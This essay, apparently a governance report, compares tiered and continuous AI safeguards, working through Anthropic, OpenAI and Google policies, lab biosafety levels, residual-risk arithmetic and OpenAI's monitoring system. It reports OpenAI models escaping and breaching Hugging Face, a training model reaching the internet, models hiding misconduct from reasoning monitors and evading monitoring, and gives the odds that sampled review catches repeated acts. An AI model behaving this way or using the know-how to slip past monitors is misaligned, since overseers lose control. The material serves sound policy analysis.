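OpenAI released the model anyway, partly because the other layers would remain in place. Someone who got past the monitor once might still lose their account later. Layered defence should work this way, but it also means that a developer can release a model even if one safeguard fails its test. An outsider would need to see a test of all the layers together to judge whether they were strong enough.

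### The case against bundling

A bundle of safeguards designed for one danger may suit another badly. The first of Anthropic's two thresholds for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. A model that reached it would have needed ASL-3 security but not the ASL-3 deployment standard. Yet Anthropic wrote in the same policy that the danger at this threshold generally comes from AI systems sabotaging the company from within and doesn't depend on theft. Protecting the weights from outsiders does little to prevent such sabotage. Anthropic would also have had to identify the risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level, a requirement better suited to the danger.

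OpenAI's table is similarly odd in requiring only security controls for a model at High in AI self-improvement. A model at that level would amount to giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled engineering assistant. The table instead requires safeguards against misalignment at the High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI reasons that a skilled hacking model might escape the restrictions and monitoring that the company relies on to manage every other risk. This is sensible, but a model with modest hacking skills could still do a lot of damage by sabotaging research that OpenAI had trusted it with.

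One difficult item can also delay a whole bundle, but Anthropic's policy had ways to avoid this. If the company couldn't meet ASL-3 at once, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as switching to a less capable model for one subject or keeping the weights on an isolated network. It could also continue training with only the ASL-3 security measures in place, because a model in training has no customers who could misuse it. Anthropic would have to withdraw the model or delete its weights only if temporary measures weren't enough.

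These exceptions help only when the difficult item is late. They don't help when it is out of reach, as with the protection against state-backed attackers that people expected ASL-4 to require. Karnofsky says the company could either bet heavily on long shots or improve security step by step and hope it wouldn't need ASL-4 soon. He also worries that staff who consider a safeguard unreasonable may satisfy its wording while ignoring its purpose, and come to dislike safety policies in general.

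### What ASL-3 did for Anthropic's security

Karnofsky calls the effect of ASL-3 on information security a mixture of success and failure. Anthropic expanded its security work faster and paid more attention to protecting model weights. In practice, it concentrated on a few measures, especially limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

Limiting the rate of outgoing data works because a large model's weights take up so much space. If the weights fill one terabyte, a thief who can send out a gigabyte per second needs about 17 minutes to copy them. At a megabyte per second, the theft takes more than 11 days, which gives the company much longer to notice. The limit can slow down a trusted employee as well as an outside hacker, because it doesn't depend on recognising the thief.

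Karnofsky considers the limits "a pretty good bet", though he thinks people could reasonably disagree. He worries that the limits drew attention away from the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that make a company generally harder to attack. A thief who wants the weights may come in through the same poorly protected account as one who wants customer data. Karnofsky doesn't say how much of this work Anthropic neglected, so his concern is hard to check. But it is consistent with the bundle, which committed Anthropic to protecting the weights and so gave it an obvious reason to put that first.

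Anthropic staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it required stopping even skilled technical employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't require protection against such employees, and he believes Anthropic probably met this lower bar even without the limits on outgoing data.

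The change of 14 May settled the question in favour of the lower bar. Anthropic justified it by the nature of the threat, and Karnofsky's account suggests that the company also could not have met the higher bar. Both explanations can be true, but a company that narrows a standard just before it has to meet it should expect outsiders to doubt its official reason, even if that reason is good.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

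OpenAI and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, disagreed about which safeguards OpenAI's High cybersecurity tier included. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group accused the company of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that it said were required. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so omitting a required safeguard could lead to a fine of up to millions of dollars.

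OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model combined High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy. OpenAI admitted that its framework was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify the condition in future versions. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, responded that the framework didn't seem ambiguous to him.

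The critics have the better case on the wording. The framework's requirements for High unconditionally include safeguards against misalignment for any large-scale internal use. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear only in the description of the risk, not in what OpenAI promised to do. OpenAI can point out that a safeguard should apply only where the risk it addresses exists. OpenAI also has some support from a separate table, which lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy in a model that has reached High.

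The two interpretations differ less in practice than they seem to, because OpenAI accepts a model's inability to carry out harmful tasks by itself as one argument that there is protection against misalignment. Even on the critics' reading, the company could therefore have met the requirement by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, though it would have had to do so in a report on its safeguards. The evidence was also thin, since OpenAI conceded in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

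Outside testers got mixed results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that Irregular, a security company, gave it.

OpenAI couldn't rely on its monitoring either, which it said would not be adequate for a report on safeguards against misalignment. It had been monitoring its employees' use of such models for five months, but the checks ran only after a model had acted, so they couldn't prevent harm. The company did think the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency to act against its developers' intentions.

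The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that these newer models had apparently worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

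On OpenAI's interpretation, a model that stays at High in cybersecurity can still come to need more safeguards once it becomes autonomous enough. This creates a second threshold within the High tier that outsiders can't see, and OpenAI hadn't defined a measurable level of autonomy that would trigger it. A tier can attach conditions to some of its safeguards, but each condition then needs its own test.

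### Google's Security Level 2+

A developer can also split a bundle and add only the parts needed for a particular danger. Google has done this by creating a level between two of RAND's five security levels. For each level, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) gives a rough upper limit on what an attack might cost.

| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | Budget for one attack |
|---|---|---|
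| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking organisations | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

An attacker at RAND's level 3 can spend a hundred times as much as one at level 2. Google has an intermediate tier, "Security Level 2+", which starts from level 2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. These may include background checks, teams that watch for insider threats, practice attacks by experts who imitate advanced hackers, and staff ready to respond at any hour.

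Google recommends level 2+ for models that reach its critical levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. It argues that the people who would gain most from help with weapons are unlikely to be able to mount the kind of attack that RAND's level 3 should stop. For cyberattacks, it expects automated defences to limit the damage from a stolen model, and doesn't think the benefits of higher security would outweigh the harm to innovation.

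Google raises its recommended security level to 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and to 4 for one that can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers trying to improve AI. A thief could use such a model to build still more capable ones. Google can vary security in this way because it chooses deployment safeguards through a separate process, rather than tying a fixed set of them to each security level.

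Level 2+ is a better fit for Google but a less precise label. Its extra measures address much the same attackers as RAND's level 3, but it isn't meant to be as strong. For example, level 3 may add measures that stop any one person from reaching the weights alone and that prevent data from leaking out. The measures against leaks are similar to the limits on outgoing data that Anthropic worked on for ASL-3. Google says only what each level "may include", so another company could claim to be at level 2+ with quite different protections. Google also allows itself to use less security than it recommends if it judges that adequate, for instance because its protections match those of similar models elsewhere.

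### Half-levels in biology laboratories

Laboratories that handle microbes have also added intermediate levels. Many use the label "BSL-2+", which usually means a room built for biosafety level 2 where staff follow some or all of the working practices of level 3. The official US guidelines don't define this level, but they recommend the combination for growing research quantities of HIV. The virus doesn't normally spread through the air, so careful handling of needles and concentrated samples matters much more than the controlled airflow of a level 3 building.

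"BSL-2+" has no official definition, so each institution decides what the plus adds, and visiting scientists have to ask which precautions apply. One institution may require respirators, while another may require only an extra pair of gloves and more training.

The World Health Organization went further in December 2020, when the fourth edition of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* stopped relying on the four biosafety levels used in the previous edition. Laboratories often chose a level from the type of microbe alone, although the danger also depends on what people do with it. Looking at a dead bacterium under a microscope is much safer than growing large amounts of the same bacterium in liquid. A laboratory that ignores the difference may pay for an expensive building it doesn't need and then struggle to maintain it.

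The new manual starts with core requirements for all laboratories, such as good working practices, training and protective clothing. Each laboratory then assesses how likely its work is to cause an infection or a release, and how serious the consequences would be. If the core requirements aren't enough, the laboratory adds "heightened control measures" aimed at the particular risk. For example, if a procedure produces an infectious mist, staff may need to work in a ventilated cabinet and wear respirators, while a procedure that uses sharp instruments calls for other precautions.

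It is hard to say how well the change has worked. The manual is non-binding guidance, and the United States, Canada and the European Union still use numbered levels in their own rules or guidelines. A laboratory that follows the new approach may therefore still have to tell regulators, funders and collaborators which level it meets. There appears to be no published comparison of infections or escapes before and after the change, and making one would be difficult because many countries don't systematically record laboratory infections.

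The approach also depends on the person who assesses the risk. An inexperienced laboratory manager can follow a fixed list for level 2, but may not notice that a new procedure creates an infectious mist. The core requirements limit the damage from such a mistake because they apply whatever the assessment concludes.

Even the WHO kept a fixed bundle of safeguards for the most dangerous laboratory work. A laboratory that handles a virus such as Ebola still needs the full set of "maximum containment measures", because a sealed suit does not protect people outside the building if the laboratory releases unfiltered air.

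## How safeguards can scale continuously with risk

Under the WHO's newer manual, a laboratory estimates the risk of a procedure and adds measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. An AI developer can do the same for a model. If the developer can estimate the risk and adjust its safeguards finely enough, protection will increase continuously with risk.

### The residual-risk rule

The developer first decides how much residual risk it will tolerate, *R*. It then estimates *r*, the risk the model would pose with no safeguards at all. Both could be expected damage in dollars per year. Safeguards that remove a share *p* of the risk leave (1 − *p*)*r*, which must be no more than *R*. The developer therefore needs

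*p* ≥ 1 − *R*/*r*.

With a tolerance of $10 million a year and an unprotected risk of $40 million, the safeguards must remove 75 percent.

| Unprotected risk | Share that safeguards must remove | Test attacks they must stop in a row to show it |
|---|---|---|
| *R* or less | 0% | none |
| 2*R* | 50% | 5 |
| 4*R* | 75% | 11 |
| 10*R* | 90% | 29 |
| 100*R* | 99% | 299 |

A model with a risk below *R* still needs no safeguards, but above *R* the required protection increases gradually. A model at 1.01*R* needs safeguards that remove 1 percent of its risk. If the developer mistakes a model at 1.1*R* for one at *R*, the residual risk is 10 percent too high. By contrast, in the earlier example of a tier boundary at 60, the residual risk just below the boundary was ten times the residual risk just above it.

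As the risk rises from 10*R* to 100*R*, the share of harm that safeguards must stop rises by only nine percentage points, from 90% to 99%, but the share they may let through falls to a tenth of what it was. If a developer had layers of defence that each stopped half of the harm and failed independently, it would need one layer at 2*R*, two at 4*R*, four at 10*R* and seven at 100*R*. The cost of safeguards would then grow much more slowly than the risk.

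In practice, layers tend to fail together, since an attacker who can talk a model out of refusing is probably good at fooling its filter too. If attackers who can get past every layer account for 2 percent of the potential harm, adding layers can't remove more than 98 percent of it. The developer then can't safely release any model whose *r* is above 50*R*, unless it lowers *r* itself, for example by filtering the training data. So the continuous rule also has a stopping point, which depends on the best available safeguards.

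The last column of the table shows how much harder the protection becomes to prove. To be 95 percent confident that at most one attack in ten succeeds, testers must see 29 attacks fail in a row. For one in a hundred, they must see 299. These numbers are optimistic because they hold only if the test attacks are a fair sample of real ones. A filter that has stopped 299 ordinary attacks may fail most of the time once someone finds an effective jailbreak. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex that worked on 78 percent of its test requests.

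OpenAI wants developers to write structured safety arguments before they continue any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI models become complex in new ways at each level of capability. Evidence that a safeguard removed 99 percent of the risk from one model may therefore not apply to the next.

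### Which safeguards a developer can adjust

A developer can follow the rule closely only with safeguards that come in small increments.

| Safeguard | What the developer can vary |
|---|---|
| Filters | The danger score above which they block a request |
| Monitoring | The share of activity reviewed, and how often |
| Identity checks | Which users and functions need them, and how strict they are |
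| Rollout | The number of customers with access |
| Testing | The number of testers and hours |
| Limits on outgoing data | The permitted rate |
| Isolated networks | Very little |
| Specialised hardware, such as chips that keep data encrypted during processing | Very little |

The tradeoff is clearest in filters, where blocking more harmful requests also means blocking more harmless ones. A hypothetical filter gives harmless requests an average danger score of 0 and harmful ones an average of 4, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. To block 75 percent of harmful requests, the developer sets the cut-off at about 3.3, which also blocks 0.04 percent of harmless ones. Lowering the cut-off to block 90 percent of harmful requests raises the share of harmless requests blocked to 0.33 percent. Blocking 99 percent raises it to 4.7 percent, about 14 times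 the share at 90 percent.

A better filter gives the same protection with fewer refusals of ordinary traffic and less computing. Anthropic's researchers tested one in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. The filter cut the share that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. If harm is proportional to successful attempts, that is a 95 percent reduction, enough for a model at about 19*R*. The filter refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported a refusal rate of 0.05 percent, and Anthropic put the extra computing at about 1 percent. Most of the saving came from screening every exchange with a check that uses very little computing and passing only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more.

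OpenAI adjusted this kind of cut-off before it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that both models had become easier to jailbreak, so the company changed the point at which they refuse high-risk requests. Thezvi thinks this only partly fixed the problem, but a developer could make this correction without moving the models to another tier.

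### OpenAI's monitoring

The monitoring that OpenAI described on 18 August 2026 also runs a check that needs little computing before ones that need more. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's reasoning, its use of tools and the whole sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

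OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the activity.

OpenAI's overhead figure of roughly 20 percent covers only the computing used to run the monitored models, and it varies a lot between workloads. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers and hasn't disclosed what share of its computing it monitors. A company can greatly reduce its overall overhead by monitoring a smaller share. If OpenAI monitored half of the computing used to run its models, the overall overhead would be 10 percent, compared with 2 percent if it monitored a tenth.

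However, OpenAI has mostly set monitoring coverage in steps. In August, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For GPT-6 Astra, it extended the requirement to all other tool use. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by late October, this full coverage applied to any model at least as capable as Astra, and OpenAI monitored most workloads for models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. The Hugging Face incident had begun in evaluations where these monitors weren't running.

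OpenAI can also adjust other settings by small amounts. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* reports that the company tunes its classifiers to catch as much as possible and accepts more false alarms as a result. It also sends a random 5 percent of unflagged activity to the next stage, where another AI model reviews it. An agent doing something the classifiers can't recognise would face a 5 percent chance of review each time. The chance of at least one review would be 51 percent after 14 such acts and 95 percent after 59. With a 10 percent sample, it would reach 95 percent after 29 acts. Sampling is much less useful against a single irreversible act, such as publishing the weights. The reviewing model checks all of OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs and all of its employees' use of its coding agent.

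The evidence that the system works is encouraging but limited. When OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident, the new monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face's systems. Diario TI notes that nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of this reconstruction. Better evidence comes from a live case in September, when a model in training got onto the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

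More monitoring doesn't always bring proportionally more protection. If training penalises a model whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, the model may learn to hide the misconduct, as OpenAI has seen. The company therefore leaves the model's reward unchanged when a monitor flags something in training. Models may also get better at evading monitors as they become more capable. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra did. If a new model doubles *r* and also gets past an unchanged monitor twice as often, the residual risk quadruples.

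### Access and isolation

The developer can also control who uses a model. If malicious users are spread evenly among customers, releasing a model to a tenth of them cuts the potential misuse by about 90 percent. Identity checks can reduce misuse by a larger share than they reduce overall use, because they discourage malicious users more than others. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose three tiers of access, with conditions that tighten gradually within the middle tier. Anyone might download a model at the bottom of that tier, while a model near the top might require registration, proof of identity and monitoring. Models whose safeguards have held up in tests would get the widest access their tier allows. Toh and Jain want regulators or other independent bodies, rather than developers, to run the system. The proposal is untested.

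Isolation is much harder to vary by degrees. In November 2026, OpenAI said it now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. It restricts what a model can do inside a sandbox, runs the sandbox on a virtual machine that separates it from the underlying computer, and cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. Removing 90 percent of the cluster's connections would still leave it online. The developer can add or remove whole barriers, but each one takes engineering work, which is why so many Astra jobs had to wait in August.

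Limits on outgoing data are partly continuous. A developer must first install the equipment, but can then set the rate as finely as it likes.

### Choosing a tolerance

The rule depends on good values for *R* and *r*. Other industries have numbers for *R*. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of US aviation, where failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. For a plane that flies 3,000 hours a year, this limit equals one such failure in about 330,000 years.

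Britain's nuclear regulator uses two limits for the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. If the risk is between the limits, the operator must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

No comparable number exists for AI. Choosing one requires deciding how to weigh a model's benefits against its harms, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do when all of these are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to make these decisions. It also matters whether the number applies to each developer or to all of them together, because if ten developers each stay within a tolerance of *R*, the public may still face a risk of 10*R*.

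Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in explicit risk thresholds. A developer that states its risk tolerance in advance can't easily justify accepting more risk later. It can also allocate its safety resources consistently across different dangers, and it isn't locked into safeguards chosen before a danger was well understood. But risk estimates for AI are still very unreliable, and a hard limit would tempt developers to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely primarily on the capability thresholds. Risk estimates can also inform particular decisions, but shouldn't settle them alone. If the estimates improve, they can be given more weight.

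That is good advice for deciding whether to build or release a model, because a bad estimate could then do enormous damage. It is less persuasive for setting the exact cut-off of a filter, because the developer has to choose one anyway and a rough estimate of the risk is a better guide than none.

### Pairing risk with control

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has proposed a way to make a risk tolerance measurable. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and colleagues, pairs key risk indicators, such as a model's score on a hacking benchmark, with key control indicators, which measure how well the safeguards work. When a model reaches a given level on a risk indicator, the developer must reach a level on the paired control indicator chosen to keep the residual risk within the tolerance.

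For example, a developer might estimate that a benchmark score of 40 corresponds to a risk of 4*R* and a score of 55 to 10*R*. It would then require safeguards that stop 75 percent of attacks at 40 and 90 percent at 55. The developer can also set requirements for scores between these two tiers, because each tier is defined by the share of attacks stopped rather than by a list of measures. If risk rises by the same factor with each point, a score of 47.5 corresponds to 6.3*R* and requires safeguards that stop 84 percent of attacks.

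*Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (2025), by Pistillo of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also proposes finer triggers. It would replace broad capability levels with a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller abilities that make up a dangerous one. Developers would then choose safeguards based on what their safety cases show and how confident they are in those cases. Under the residual-risk rule, a developer with little confidence would have to plan for a higher value of *r*.

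### Estimating the risk in numbers

To estimate *r*, analysts break a kind of attack into factors and multiply them. Say a model would attract 200 criminals, each of whom attempts four attacks a year. It raises the probability that an attack succeeds by 5 percentage points, and a successful attack does $1 million of damage. The unprotected risk is

200 × 4 × 0.05 × $1 million = $40 million a year.

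Steve Barrett, Malcolm Murray and colleagues built nine risk models for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They split each attack into steps and estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. They asked experts to estimate these factors from an AI model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, and used AI models to simulate more experts. They then repeatedly drew random values from all the estimates to produce a range of possible harm instead of a single figure.

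Those ranges can be wide enough to undermine the rule. Suppose that each of the four factors in the example has a 90 percent chance of lying between half and double its estimate, and that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The 90 percent range for the total risk then runs from a quarter of the combined estimate to four times it, or from $10 million to $160 million. With a tolerance of $10 million, the developer may need anything from no safeguards to safeguards that remove 94 percent of the risk. If the errors are all in the same direction, for instance because the experts share a mistaken assumption, the combined error can reach a factor of 16.

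The average of the whole range is about $57 million, compared with a middle estimate of $40 million, because the high values lie much further from the middle than the low ones. A developer that wants to keep expected harm within its tolerance should use the average, which means aiming to remove 82 percent of the risk instead of 75. It should aim higher still if underprotection is worse than overprotection.

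A quantitative risk model is useful even when its total risk estimate is unreliable, because it shows which factor causes most of the uncertainty. If nobody knows whether 50 or 800 criminals would use an AI model, a few months of data on attempted misuse may improve the estimate more than another benchmark would. Risk is harder to estimate for attacks that nobody has carried out. Criminals break into companies every day, so analysts can estimate how often it happens, but they have no past cases of AI-assisted biological attacks to work from.

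### How Google weighs a release

Google DeepMind's process for choosing release safeguards comes close to continuous scaling, though it does not quantify the risk. Staff develop safeguards for the particular model, test them and assess the residual risk, repeating these steps as needed. A review body must find the residual risk acceptable before the release.

The estimate can account for how well the safeguards resist attack, how likely people are to misuse the model, and how much more capable it may become after the assessment. The size of the release also matters, since a small private release may pose much less risk than a public one. Safeguards have to be stronger if past incidents suggest that misuse is common, and can be weaker if it is rare. Google may revise its safeguards after the release when new incidents change its assessment of the risk.

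Google's allowance for rivals' weaker safeguards can greatly reduce the share of risk that its own safeguards must remove. Say a model has an unprotected risk of 10*R*, but 80 percent of the harm would happen anyway because attackers would use an equally capable rival model. Releasing the model then adds a risk of only 2*R*, and its safeguards need to remove 50 percent of that instead of 90 percent of the original 10*R*. If the rival later fixes its safeguards, Google's would need to remove the full 90 percent. A developer that relies on this argument has to keep track of its rivals for as long as its model is on sale.

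The process starts when a model reaches a critical or tracked level. Google treats a model below these thresholds as acceptable without the process. Above them, protection can vary with the circumstances. But Google never defines "acceptable". It says that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". An outsider can't derive *R* from this, or tell whether *R* was the same for two different models.

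### A mixed design for a model that can hack

A developer can combine the two approaches by using tiers to set the security measures that can't be partly implemented, and estimated risk to set the adjustable ones. Google already does roughly this.

Rowan, an invented model, is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its developer tolerates $10 million of expected harm a year and estimates that Rowan would cause $100 million without safeguards. Rowan's abilities put it in a tier with fixed minimum safeguards. The developer must keep the weights on an isolated network, have two people approve any access to them, and train the model without an internet connection. These measures take months to build, so they don't depend on the latest risk estimate.

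OpenAI made a similar choice when it couldn't rule out the Critical tier for the real Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's measures include isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of the weights.

With the floor in place, Rowan's developer estimates a 2 percent chance per year that someone steals the weights. A thief could run the model without filters, so theft adds 2 percent of $100 million, or $2 million, to the expected harm. That leaves $8 million for misuse by customers. In the 98 percent of cases without a theft, customers could do $100 million of harm, so the safeguards on Rowan's release may let through at most 8/98, or 8.2 percent, of that harm.

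The developer uses three of them. Identity checks for the most advanced functions keep out half of the potential harm, a filter blocks 75 percent of what remains, and monitoring stops 35 percent of the rest before it does damage. Together they let through

0.5 × 0.25 × 0.65 = 8.1 percent.

After an update, new tests suggest that Rowan could do twice as much harm, $200 million a year. If the developer changed nothing, the residual risk would double to about $20 million. Theft now accounts for $4 million, which leaves only $6 million for misuse by customers, so the safeguards may let through at most 6/196, or 3.1 percent. This is less than half the previous share, because the floor hasn't changed and theft uses up more of the tolerance.

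The developer tightens all three safeguards. Stricter identity checks now keep out 60 percent of the potential harm, the filter blocks 85 percent of what remains, and closer monitoring stops half of the rest, so 3 percent gets through. If the filter works like the one in the bell-curve example, it will now block about 1 in 660 harmless requests, up from 1 in 2,300. Until the new settings are ready, the developer can restrict the release. It would have to limit access to about 37 percent of customers, rather than half, because having fewer customers doesn't reduce the risk of theft.

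| Unprotected risk per year | Expected harm from theft | Left for misuse by customers | Share of misuse that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $2 million | $8 million | 91.8% |
| $200 million | $4 million | $6 million | 96.9% |
| $300 million | $6 million | $4 million | 98.6% |
| $400 million | $8 million | $2 million | 99.5% |
| $500 million | $10 million | nothing | 100% |

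At $500 million, theft alone uses up the tolerance, and no filter can make up for it, so the next tier has to begin well below that. If it begins at $300 million and its floor cuts the chance of theft to 0.2 percent, theft uses only $0.6 million of the tolerance. The safeguards on the release then need to stop 96.9 percent of misuse instead of 98.6 percent.

Costs still jump at the $300 million boundary, since the developer has to pay for the stronger floor all at once. But the residual risk is $10 million on both sides, so the model just below the boundary is no longer the most dangerous one available. The developer also has less reason to stay just below the boundary than in a purely tiered system, because it needs stricter filters and identity checks there than it would just above.

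Rowan's estimate will also move up and down by chance. A developer that adjusted its safeguards after every change would keep altering what its customers can do, and might relax a safeguard because one test result was low by chance. It could instead tighten the safeguards as soon as an estimate rises and loosen them only after a second, independent estimate confirms a fall.

Under this design, a developer can still understate a model's risk. If Rowan's true risk is $100 million and the developer puts it at $80 million, the rule lets the developer use safeguards that stop 89.3 percent of misuse instead of 91.8 percent. The residual risk is then $12.5 million, a quarter above the tolerance. This error is much smaller than the error that putting a model in the wrong tier can cause, but it is also much harder for an outsider to notice.

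## Committing to safeguards and checking that they were applied

A promise to protect a model restrains a developer only if outsiders can tell when the developer has broken it. With continuous safeguards, they may have to redo the whole risk estimate to find out. With tiers, the developer can announce a threshold and its safeguards before any model reaches the threshold. Outsiders then have to check only whether the model has crossed it and whether the safeguards are in place.

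Anthropic's first policy required the company to test its models every three months, a requirement that was very easy to check. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late. It then extended the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush. The delay was harmless, but everyone could see that the company had missed a requirement and then loosened it. This would have been much harder to see if the policy had only called for tests "as often as the risk warrants", because there would have been no deadline to miss.

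A named threshold also gives staff a deadline, because the filters must be ready before a model with a certain ability goes on sale. And it gives rival companies one point to agree on. Two developers can check whether both have reached RAND's security level 3 much more easily than whether both keep their residual risk below $10 million a year.

Many tiered policies don't make such clear promises. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most had capability thresholds, but the median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its promises. The scores depend on a demanding standard that SaferAI, where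 most of the researchers worked, had helped develop. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so clearer promises were feasible.

### Rules and standards

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when the content of the law is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a court decides afterwards whether a driver went too fast.

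A detailed rule takes more work to write than a vague standard but less work to apply. Suppose a developer needs 30 staff-months to write a rule about filters and one more to apply it to each model, while a standard takes five staff-months to write and six to apply to each model. After five models, both have taken 35 staff-months, and from then on the rule takes less work in total. A developer can therefore save work by writing rules for situations that come up often and in similar forms, and using standards for rare and varied ones.

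Every model that knows a lot about viruses needs a filter that resists jailbreaks, so it makes sense for developers to commit to that requirement in advance. But a model that can automate AI research raises problems nobody has dealt with before, and a rule written years earlier could easily require the wrong safeguards.

Tiers aren't always rules, and continuous safeguards aren't always standards.

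| | Content fixed in advance | Content judged afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered | No more than 6 tonnes of chlorine on site | Stronger safeguards if a model can "significantly help" novices |
| Continuous | A published formula that sets filter strength from test scores | Safeguards must keep the residual risk "acceptable" |

A published formula could bind a developer as tightly as a tier, because anyone with the test scores could work out the required protection. In practice, though, continuous safeguards tend to depend on standards that need interpretation, because estimating risk takes a lot of judgement.

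An independent court decides whether a legal standard has been met, but an AI developer usually judges its own compliance, so its standards constrain it less. California's Senate Bill 53 brings in an outside judge, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework. The law also gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, which are harder to violate.

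### What the Oxford group recommended

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to discuss a common standard for tiers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, June 2025) presents their conclusions and recommends tiers based on expected harm rather than on capability alone, each with responses that the developer specifies in advance. Shared tiers would let governments add up the risk from all companies, which is difficult when every company uses its own categories.

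The group wanted numerical estimates wherever possible, as in cybersecurity, where past incidents provide a baseline. For dangers that nobody can estimate well, such as losing control of an AI system, developers would define tiers by scenarios. The highest tier would be a fully realized scenario, and lower tiers would be partial versions of it. Developers would classify a system repeatedly, from before training until after release. Safety buffers below each threshold would be wider in higher tiers, and developers would need stronger evidence to shrink them.

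Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to choose the safeguards for a tier. A regulator could require particular measures whatever they cost, which may be better while the science is immature or if the regulator doesn't trust companies to weigh cost against risk. Alternatively, a company could choose any combination of safeguards that keeps risk within a set budget, and either outside auditors would check the result or the company would have to report on it. The second option is close to the residual-risk rule for continuous safeguards, so the group supports tiers without rejecting continuous scaling.

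The group also concluded that governments and the public should decide how much risk is acceptable, because companies are under pressure to cut corners on their most capable systems. The memo records expert opinion and doesn't test whether common tiers would change what companies do.

### What Anthropic put in place of the higher levels

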